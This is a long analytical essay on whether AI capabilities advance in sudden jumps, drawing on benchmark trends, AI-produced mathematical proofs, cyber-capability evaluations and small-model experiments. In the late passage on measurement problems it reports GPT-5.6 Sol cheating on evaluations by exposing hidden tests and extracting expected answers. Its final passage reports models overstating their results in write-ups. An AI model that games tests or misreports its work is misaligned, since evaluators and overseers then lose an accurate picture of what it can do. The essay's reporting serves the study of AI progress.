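| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
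| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

The third version puts the model in a small game with no instructions. At its launch in spring 2026, the best leading model scored 0.37%, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. Claude Opus 5 later raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2%, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September, about six months after the launch, whereas models had taken five years to beat the first version.

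The lower rows of the table show that results on an easier test can be a poor guide to results on a harder one. DeepSeek's model is four points behind GPT-6.2 on the first version and 94 points behind on the third. Anyone who judged the field by these smaller models would still think AI was far from solving the third version.

Some of the progress on ARC-AGI-3 came from the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% instead of 62.7% with a setup that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize also recorded a lower cost, $19,000 instead of $26,000. Outsiders can make such combinations too. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system by Jens Lehmann and two colleagues that can produce a program to imitate a game's rules, test it against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. In late July, the system scored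 100% for $2,986 on the public demonstration games, which anyone can study in advance. That score is therefore not comparable with the official record of 30.2%, which Opus 5 set around the same time.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence backed by about thirty countries. He and two lead writers issued an update in October 2025 because they found the field moving too fast for an annual report. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) point out that reasoning models had improved largely without larger training runs. For example, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from over a hundred fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% in ten months. They concluded that clever techniques remain to be found and that AI is more likely to keep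 improving than to level off. Later events have supported this conclusion, but the success of one technique is weak evidence about how many others exist. It is better evidence against a popular reason for calm in 2024, the belief that progress would stall once companies could no longer make their training runs much bigger.

### Mathematics in autumn 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about ninety years mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, proves that a fluid that starts at rest can blow up under a smooth outside force. The proof comes with a computer-checked version in Lean.

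Much of the strategy came from two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By 2023 they had proved that a fluid without friction can blow up, by combining an infinite series of well-behaved flows. Each flow needed only a smooth force, but the forces together became too rough to meet the prize's conditions. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the remaining hurdle as finding a series whose combined force stays smooth. OpenAI's system did so, as did Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who used several AI models to solve the frictionless problem with a smooth force. (Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI benefited from his work, and OpenAI denies having seen it.)

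OpenAI ran many copies of one new model in groups whose members could message each other. Different groups got different versions of each problem, so some tried to prove that smooth flows always stay smooth while others tried to find a blowup. Nearly a hundred agents first took about fifty hours to solve the frictionless problem with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later, its staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

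The agents' combined working time was at most about a hundred years, in less than four days. They wrote 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, about 13 million each, and 300 billion on all the problems together. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, while Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that the computing cost several million dollars.

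It is hard to tell how much of the result came from the new model and how much from using so many copies together. It would help to run a single small group of agents on the new model, and 10,000 agents on an older one. OpenAI hasn't published either experiment, so there is no equivalent of DeepMind's table for AlphaGo. The company had been training the model only since 28 August, described it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and switched to a better version partway through. But the exchange of ideas between groups did guide the agents that found the proof.

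Buckmaster and Alpöge had a computer-checked proof of their frictionless result by 22 August, six days before OpenAI began to train the new model, so that model wasn't essential for everything. But their progress had been slow for most of a year, and two experts were directing the work. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, Anthropic proved that VP and VNP, two important classes in algebraic complexity theory, are different, and thezvi reports that Google was producing proofs as well. These results from other companies suggest that better models, which all three companies had, were the main reason for the progress, rather than OpenAI's particular way of organising agents.

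Mathematicians had no regular measure of progress that could have shown the change. The closest was the FrontierMath benchmark, but GPT-6 Astra's score was already nearly perfect, so a stronger model could hardly improve on it. The number of Millennium problems solved is no better as a measure. People had solved one of the seven in 26 years, and AI then helped to settle two more in less than three months. At the old rate, two more would have taken about fifty years, but a rate based on one event is very unreliable. Specialists did have signs that Navier–Stokes was becoming easier to attack. Córdoba recalls that ten years ago nobody believed such a blowup was possible, and a series of results after 2013 changed many minds.

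Even the staff of OpenAI, the leading company, learned what their model could do only a few days before it solved Navier–Stokes. OpenAI started the project on 1 September after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and it acknowledged in its announcement that the agents "surprised us" by solving the frictionless one.

This matters to the wider question because AI research is also partly mathematical. In a November lecture reported by BetaKit (2026), Christiano argued that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than the previous decade had. He asked what would happen if AI did the same for machine learning. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and that its experiments need a lot of computing. But companies are investing far more in automating AI research than anyone has ever invested in pure mathematics.

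Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. The length of the first version is therefore a weaker objection to Byrnes's idea that a hard problem can have a fairly simple answer.

### Combinations that disappointed

These four cases are famous because they worked. They show that combining known methods can produce large gains, but not how often it does, because nobody has counted the thousands of combinations that researchers tried and dropped. The age of the methods is also weak evidence about how suddenly AI could advance, since almost every invention uses older parts. In all four cases, unlike in many jobs, a computer could check the result: who won a game of Go, whether a model predicted the next word, whether an answer matched the known one, and whether a proof was valid. Methods that depend on millions of scored attempts may do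 less for managing a hospital, where the results are slow to appear and people disagree about what counts as success.

Some early attempts to combine existing methods failed at Go. Programs that combined neural networks with reinforcement learning had mastered backgammon by 1994, and over the next decade several researchers tried the same combination on Go. Their programs remained weak even on small boards. A sensible person in 2003 could have concluded that the combination didn't suit Go, which was true with the networks and computers of the time.

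DeepMind also found that a component that plays better on its own can make the whole system play worse. The policy network that had improved through self-play won more than 80% of its games against the one trained to copy human moves, yet AlphaGo played better with the network that copied humans. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans consider a useful variety of moves, while self-play had taught the stronger network to concentrate on one. In another test, a larger setup predicted experts' moves more accurately than the match version and won 69% of games against it without search. Within AlphaGo's search, the larger setup won only 5%, because each evaluation took more than ten times as long.

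AlphaGo's success led many people to expect that tree search would also improve language models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried this while developing R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. But text can continue in far more ways than a game of Go, and DeepSeek struggled to train a network that could reliably judge a half-finished argument. It instead trained R1 with a simpler method, in which the model wrote complete solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

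## What capability trends show about jumps

Putting nearly all the leading models on one scale and looking for breaks in the trend is a fairer check than looking at a few famous successes. Two scales cover enough years to be useful. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that an AI can complete.

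### How the two scales work

A single benchmark can't supply a long trend. Models soon get almost everything right, and their scores on the harder test that replaces it are not comparable with the old ones. Examiners have a similar problem when students sit different papers, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* adapts their solution, item response theory. It assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

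score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models connect the tests they did take. Epoch sets the arbitrary scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

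The slopes matter a good deal to anyone looking for jumps. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the original ARC-AGI puzzles are equally difficult on Epoch's scale, but scores on them rise at very different speeds:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of general capability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. If the best models gain 14 points a year, that rise takes two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI. The same steady progress therefore looks gradual or sudden depending on the test.

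METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. It uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape that Epoch uses, to show how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve gives the agent a 50% and an 80% chance of success. Both horizons are in human working time, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

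GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Extending a curve through those two points to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute. This is only a rough indication of how far GPT-5 was from being dependable, because METR doesn't publish 99% figures. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

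The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can also be measured as a delay. Going from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes to its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes takes about two and a half doublings, or eleven months at the pace of 2025. It actually took a little less. Flare's *Anthropic Mythos, AI, and Cybersecurity* gives Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced eight months after GPT-5, horizons of 16 hours at 50% and three hours at 80%. AI first succeeds at tasks of a given length about half the time, so there is some warning before it becomes reliable at them, but less than a year.

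### The record since 2023

Epoch AI fits two straight lines to the best ECI scores. Non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year since the first one appeared in September 2024.

The second line also starts higher. In mid-September 2024 it stood at about 137, and the older line at a little under 133. The difference of nearly five points equals about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. This jump was real but small. The faster pace has mattered much more, because the extra eight points a year added up to sixteen over the next two years, more than three times the size of the jump. Many technologies in AI Impacts' study likewise jumped and then kept improving faster than before.

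Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the pace of progress had changed by comparing eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single line with no acceleration fitted best. Several curves that bend steadily upward did almost as well as the separate lines, so it is unclear from these data whether progress changed speed once or is still speeding up.

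Even a large change of pace takes time to confirm. METR suggested in March 2025 that horizons might have been growing faster since 2024, but it based this on only six models. Epoch's April 2026 report came nineteen months after the first reasoning models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, proposes using such an index to detect accelerations caused by AI doing AI research. Epoch AI cautions that the paper tested for a single breakpoint, whereas a real acceleration might be continuous and need another method.

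Since the reasoning models arrived, most steps have been small. OpenAI's o1 beat the previous ECI record by six points in December 2024, equal to about five months of progress. Over the next year and a half, eleven more models set new records, each by at most 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress. Epoch's uncertainty about a single model's score is typically about three points either way.

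The autumn of 2026 brought another large step. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, five points equals just over four months of progress. GPT-6 Astra was already about two months old, so by AI Impacts' method, which subtracts the time that has passed, Fable 5.2 was only about two months ahead. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

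Epoch's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, predicted a score of about 168 for early November, with a 90% chance that the next record holder would score between roughly 164 and 174. Fable 5.2 scored six points above the prediction, at the very top of that range. Part of that gap may come from changes in the scale, because Epoch re-estimates every model's score whenever new results arrive. Its estimate for GPT-6 Astra, for example, rose from 166 to 169. If the scores of all recent models rose by three points, Fable 5.2 was only about three points above the trend line.

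METR's horizon has grown exponentially, and the doubling time has shortened:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | about 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025 | about 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Recent trend on METR's revised tasks | about 110 days | 10 times |

The last row comes from *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the test suite that METR revised in January 2026. It is not strictly comparable with the other rows because the trend depends somewhat on which tasks the suite contains, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges. The commentary forecasts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies are using a sizable share of their computing for reinforcement learning and can't raise it as quickly.

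When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's horizon. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, so five points may also double the 80% horizon. If so, a gain of fourteen points a year would mean 2.8 doublings, and the horizon would grow about sevenfold each year while the index rose in a straight line. Starting from three hours in April 2026, it would reach 21 hours a year later, 147 hours (nearly a working month) in 2028, and about 1,000 hours (half a working year) in 2029. This growth has no discontinuity, but an employer who assigns work by the month might not notice it until the third year, when the change would seem large.

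The five-point rule has held up moderately well. It implies that o1, which is 16 points above GPT-4, should have a horizon about ten times as long, and METR estimates 40 minutes for o1 and 4 minutes for GPT-4. But Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is only five points above GPT-5, and METR put its horizon at 12 hours, against about three for GPT-5 on the revised tasks. That is two doublings, where the rule implies one. The horizon may have started to grow faster relative to the index, or the 12-hour estimate may be wrong.

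### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, describing it as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own systems, in a programme called Project Glasswing, rather than releasing it to the public. The model is a good test case for a jump because Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling it a leap, and outsiders then measured how large the leap was.

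Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a version of the ECI. Scores had risen in a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released two weeks later, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

These benchmarks mostly test exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview could often make a program run code of the attacker's choosing, which earlier models could rarely do. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), likewise reports continued improvement on short hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. On one simulated network, Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview carried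 out the full attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. Epoch had to leave this result, the most abrupt change in the record, out of its trend line because AISI did not publish the average score that the index needs.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, which greatly increased the amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had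 already scanned. Mozilla, by contrast, rated Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch found no public test that gave an older model and Mythos Preview the same money and the same code, which a fair comparison would require.

Sceptics can also suspect that a company tuned its model to the tests. Epoch concedes that developers can do this and that the ECI would then overrate their models. Tuning probably doesn't explain the whole lead. Much of it came from four sets of tests. Anthropic created one of them, but AISI, a government body, designed and ran another, which used simulated networks. Some of the doubt arose because AISI and others first tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was about level with GPT-5.5, and because several of the older benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models.

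People also dispute whose trend Mythos Preview broke. According to thezvi, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculated that the model was well above Anthropic's own trend on the ECI but only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models, which would mean Anthropic had mostly caught up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the calculation was meaningful. Naam's comparison is the right one for judging whether the whole field has leapt, since a company that catches up with its rivals doesn't extend what AI can do. But his result concerns general capability, and a model can be close to the trend overall and well above it in one area. Epoch compared Mythos Preview with the security scores of all companies and still found it ahead.

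AI Impacts recorded only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress, about seventeen times as large as a seven-month jump. At the present rate, ten years of progress on the ECI would be 140 points. The best score has risen by only 64 points since February 2023, when Meta's largest LLaMA model scored 110. No plausible single model could raise the best score enough to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard.

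The practical effect was much larger than seven months suggests, partly because an attack requires both finding a flaw and exploiting it. AI was already good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. When it got better at exploiting them, all the flaws became more dangerous at once, much as adding a missing part makes the other parts useful. Epoch concludes that if models of this kind were widely available, software makers would have to patch vulnerabilities much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

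The lead also left defenders less time to prepare. Extrapolating the trend in early 2026 would have predicted exploitation skills like these around November, but they arrived in April. Wiblin adds in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that practical impact can jump even if the trend lines are straight, and that society should respond to what the model can do rather than to its lead over other models.

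### What the trends hide

A composite index smooths out jumps like the one Mythos Preview made. Many of Epoch's security benchmarks don't count towards the general ECI, and a large gain on a few tests only slightly raises an average of many. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. If scores in each field rose by 14 points a year, the six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores would equal about five months of progress.

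Some critics object to placing all models and benchmarks on a single scale, because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI, which makes no sense if each test has a single difficulty. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore rates each model on four abilities instead of one. This should detect more jumps, but only in abilities that have tests.

Tests also run out of difficult questions. A model that can barely do the hardest tasks and one that is far more capable will both get full marks, so the test can't detect a jump at the top of the scale. METR has warned since May 2026 that its suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is where it put Mythos Preview. Even below that level, the estimates are imprecise. METR had human times for only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the rest. Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in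 *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is almost four doublings, or well over a year of progress at the 2025 pace, so the horizon estimate can't show whether a model is six months ahead of the trend or six months behind it.

Cheating has also made models' capabilities harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run on the same standard agent software. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*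 that skills relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. The best-known public chart of AI progress is therefore least precise for the most capable models.

Public charts also leave out models that the public can't use. Mythos Preview is missing from Epoch's list of record holders, which goes straight from GPT-5.4 Pro in March to GPT-5.5 Pro in late April. METR tells readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, and in May it still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5. thezvi notes that public models alone could be read as showing one step at Mythos and an otherwise steady pace, but that adding Anthropic's unreleased models shows an acceleration. The public trend may therefore be several months out of date, a lag as long as the largest jump in the trend.

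All of this could make progress look smoother or slower than it is. A different problem makes AI look closer to general intelligence than it is. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. The people METR times start each task without background knowledge, like a new employee, so a task that takes them two hours might take an experienced employee much less. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also objects that the sample of people is small and biased, and that the tasks involve no other agents, few limits on resources and little penalty for mistakes. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that language models beat people on a reading-comprehension benchmark by 2018, when they were still useless for most work.

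The gap remains in the newest models. Hong gave six of them real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of Epoch's index.

How much reassurance this offers depends on whether AI is improving as fast at messy work as at clean tasks. METR found similar exponential growth in several other domains, though at different absolute levels. Suppose the horizon for messy work is one-fiftieth of METR's. If both grow sevenfold a year, messy work is only about two years behind, because seven times seven is 49. If the horizon for messy work grows more slowly, the gap widens every year and the benchmarks become more misleading. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this is happening, citing figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI.

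## Experiments on abrupt abilities and on new methods

Researchers who study public trends have to work with whatever models exist, but experimenters can train the same model a hundred times, remove one ingredient, or hide an invention from an AI and see whether it comes up with something as good. Most of these experiments use very small models, so they are better evidence of how jumps can happen than of how often they happen in the largest systems.

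### Emergent abilities and how to score them

An ability is called emergent if smaller models appear to lack it and larger ones have it, with no visible gradual improvement in between. Jason Wei and colleagues made the idea famous in 2022 with "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models", which collected dozens of examples. On one set of arithmetic problems, scores stayed close to zero for versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion weights, then rose sharply. If abilities generally arrived like this, researchers could not predict what larger models could do by testing small ones.

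In 2023, Schaeffer and two Stanford colleagues argued that harsh scoring caused most of these jumps in ability. They found that more than 92% of the apparent cases in one large collection of tests came from two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for getting some digits right, its arithmetic improved smoothly as the model got larger.

For example, suppose that the model has to get all twenty steps of a task right and that its mistakes are independent.

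| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If a task requires 20 correct steps, raising accuracy per step from 80% to 95% raises success on the whole task from about 1% to 36%. A model with 70% accuracy per step would usually score zero on a test of a hundred such tasks, and an observer might conclude that it had no ability.

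Schaeffer was right about the scoring, but the right-hand column still shows the results an employer gets when the whole task must be done. Even someone who tracks the left-hand column needs to know roughly how many steps the task has and whether the model can recover from mistakes. If a model that gets 90% of steps right learned to catch half its own errors, it would move to 95% and complete three times as many tasks with no other improvement.

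### Luck in training

Some jumps remain even with gentler scoring. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers hundreds of times on the same problem, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order in which it sees its data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

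The probability of success mostly rose gradually with model size. But researchers usually train only one model of each size, so if the smaller one happens to fail and the next one up succeeds, their graph shows a sudden jump. Zhao and colleagues also replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure of the model's worst error on any digit. The models still fell into two groups, so harsh scoring can't be the whole explanation.

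The experiments did show a real threshold, with successful runs first appearing quite suddenly when models had three layers or two attention heads (the units that decide which earlier text to draw on) in each layer. Most runs didn't succeed until the models were considerably larger, so anyone training many copies would have seen the ability in a few runs before it became common. If one run in ten succeeds at a given size, a single run will fail to show the ability 90% of the time, while at least one of ten runs will show it about 65% of the time. Repeated runs are little help with the largest models, since companies can't afford to train ten copies of each.

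Zhao and colleagues found the same split in an existing language model with half a billion weights. They reset its last layers in 80 different random ways and trained each copy further on news articles mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored at about the level of guessing or better. A model three times the size consistently reached that level at 10%. However, much of the difference between the groups came from whether a copy had learned to answer in the required format, which is a much smaller change than acquiring a new kind of intelligence.

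Chance also affects when an ability appears during training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues studied public models with 14 million to 410 million weights, ten of each size, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026). The models did simple tasks, such as continuing a sequence that had started to repeat. A model's probability of giving the right answer typically stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Except at the very start of training, copies were saved every 1,000 steps in a run of 143,000, so the rise took less than 1% of training. Larger models made the jump earlier on average. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the repetition task, while some of the smaller ones never did.

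To find what had changed inside the network, Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns of the 16 most important heads from the copy saved just after a jump and imposed them on the copy saved just before it. This recovered most of the improvement. The rest of the earlier network was evidently almost ready, so the attention patterns were a missing piece, though on a very small scale.

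These results help explain how smooth trends and sudden abilities can coexist. If a large model learns thousands of small skills abruptly but at different times, its average error can still fall smoothly. A leap to general intelligence would require many abilities to emerge together, or one ability that many others depend on. Experiments that teach small models to add or copy sequences have not shown either of these.

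### Forecasting a jump from inside the model

An abrupt change can still be predictable. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports an attempt to predict when a model will acquire induction, the ability to predict B after A because B followed A earlier in the text. Induction depends on a simpler component, an attention head that attends to the previous word. The experimenters watched for this head and treated its appearance as a sign that induction would follow.

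Across 30 runs with identical settings, induction appeared earlier in the runs where the component formed earlier (rank correlation 0.977, where 1 means exactly the same order). The alarm typically came 975 steps ahead, about 15% of the training run. The experimenters also forecast a 300-step window for each of 15 runs they had held back. They expected about 90% of the windows to be right, and all 15 were.

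The length of the warning depended on the settings, but the ratio between the two times was fairly stable. Over 80 runs, induction appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the component formed. If the component forms at step 5,000, induction should appear at around step 5,950. The rule also worked in all five runs of a configuration it had not been fitted to, and the experimenters recorded their predictions before they had the data.

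This is good evidence that an abrupt change can be foreseen. Earlier research helped a great deal by working out how induction operates and which part comes first. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model might come to run a company or invent a training method. The warning would also be short, since 15% of a three-month training run is about two weeks, and only people with access to the unfinished model could see it.

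### Retraining models without past inventions

The methods for building AI may also improve in jumps. Researchers can test this by retraining models with old and new methods and comparing how much computing each needs to reach the same performance. If a new method needs a tenth as much, the gain is tenfold. In a widely used 2024 estimate, Anson Ho and colleagues put the total gain for language models between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold.

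In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that gain by removing or replacing individual innovations in a small transformer. Most made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the transformer's predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), suggested a total of 21.7-fold. When they tested the changes together, the total was only 7.9-fold, because the improvements partly overlapped. Including published estimates for things they couldn't easily test, such as better training data, raised the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

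Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extended these trends to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimated an advantage of several hundredfold.

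A second gain that depends on scale came from advice on how to allocate computing power. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended using most of any increase in computing power to make the model bigger. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that the model and its training data should grow at the same rate. The two methods give similar results in small models, but the results diverge in large ones.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
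|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other changes included in the estimate | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the estimated total gain. This share is calculated using logarithms because the gains multiply. Ho's figure is about 6.5 times the estimated total.

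The extrapolation is very long, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights and GPT-3 was about 6,000 times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two trends 25% larger or smaller, the same two changes still supplied most of the gain. But researchers have spent years learning to tune large transformers and far less time on large LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. The experiments also cover methods only up to 2023, so they leave out reasoning models. The 352-fold figure is therefore weakly supported, but there is stronger evidence that the advantage grows with scale.

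Small experiments can greatly understate the gains that better methods bring at large scale. For a model trained with about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better hardware. A university group working at that scale could accurately have reported modest progress while better methods brought a company with a large data centre a gain more than a hundred times as large.

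The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same efficient design. The methods in these models appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, because their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold.

Researchers can also easily overlook a method that helps only at large scale. Suppose that a new design needs twice as much computing as the standard one in a small test, but that its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. It would match the standard design at ten times the size of the test, and be four times as efficient at a thousand times the size and 32 times as efficient at a million. A team that ran only the small test would sensibly abandon it. If another team later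 tried it in a full-sized data centre, the result would look like a sudden leap. These numbers are invented, but Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of methods that do harm at small scale and help at large scale. The advice of 2020 is a milder but real case, since later researchers traced its error partly to the small size of the models it was based on.

Small tests can still be useful. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage with models small enough to fit on a phone, because they compared several sizes rather than one. But they already knew that the transformer was worth the effort. A laboratory with a thousand untested ideas will be tempted to give each of them one small trial.

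Dependence on scale can also slow a leap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computing power to use them. If algorithms are rated 20 and computing power 100, making the algorithms five times better makes the AI five times better, but further improvements do nothing until there are more chips. In that case, AI researchers who produced a century's worth of ideas overnight would still have to wait for new data centres. The extreme case probably understates what new algorithms can do, since some improvements work at any scale, but it is a serious objection to scenarios in which better ideas alone produce an intelligence explosion within days.

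### Can AI invent the methods?

AI agents are already useful for improving training when a computer can score every attempt. *an apple picking model for ai r and d* describes an agent that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, set to work on a small language model. Over about two days, the agent tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together reduced training time by around 11%. In a public contest to train a small model as quickly as possible, entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records, and credited AI with helping on four recent ones.

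Small gains of this kind can matter. METR (2026) notes that Muon, a contribution to the same contest, has been used to train very large models. Muon is an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. But METR also warns that the useful ideas may already be in an AI's training data, so setting a record doesn't prove that the AI invented anything. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also points out that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering rather than coming up with research ideas and deciding which to pursue.

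In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested invention more directly by asking AI models to find a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which had already been exposed to the human method, did better but still didn't fully solve the problem.

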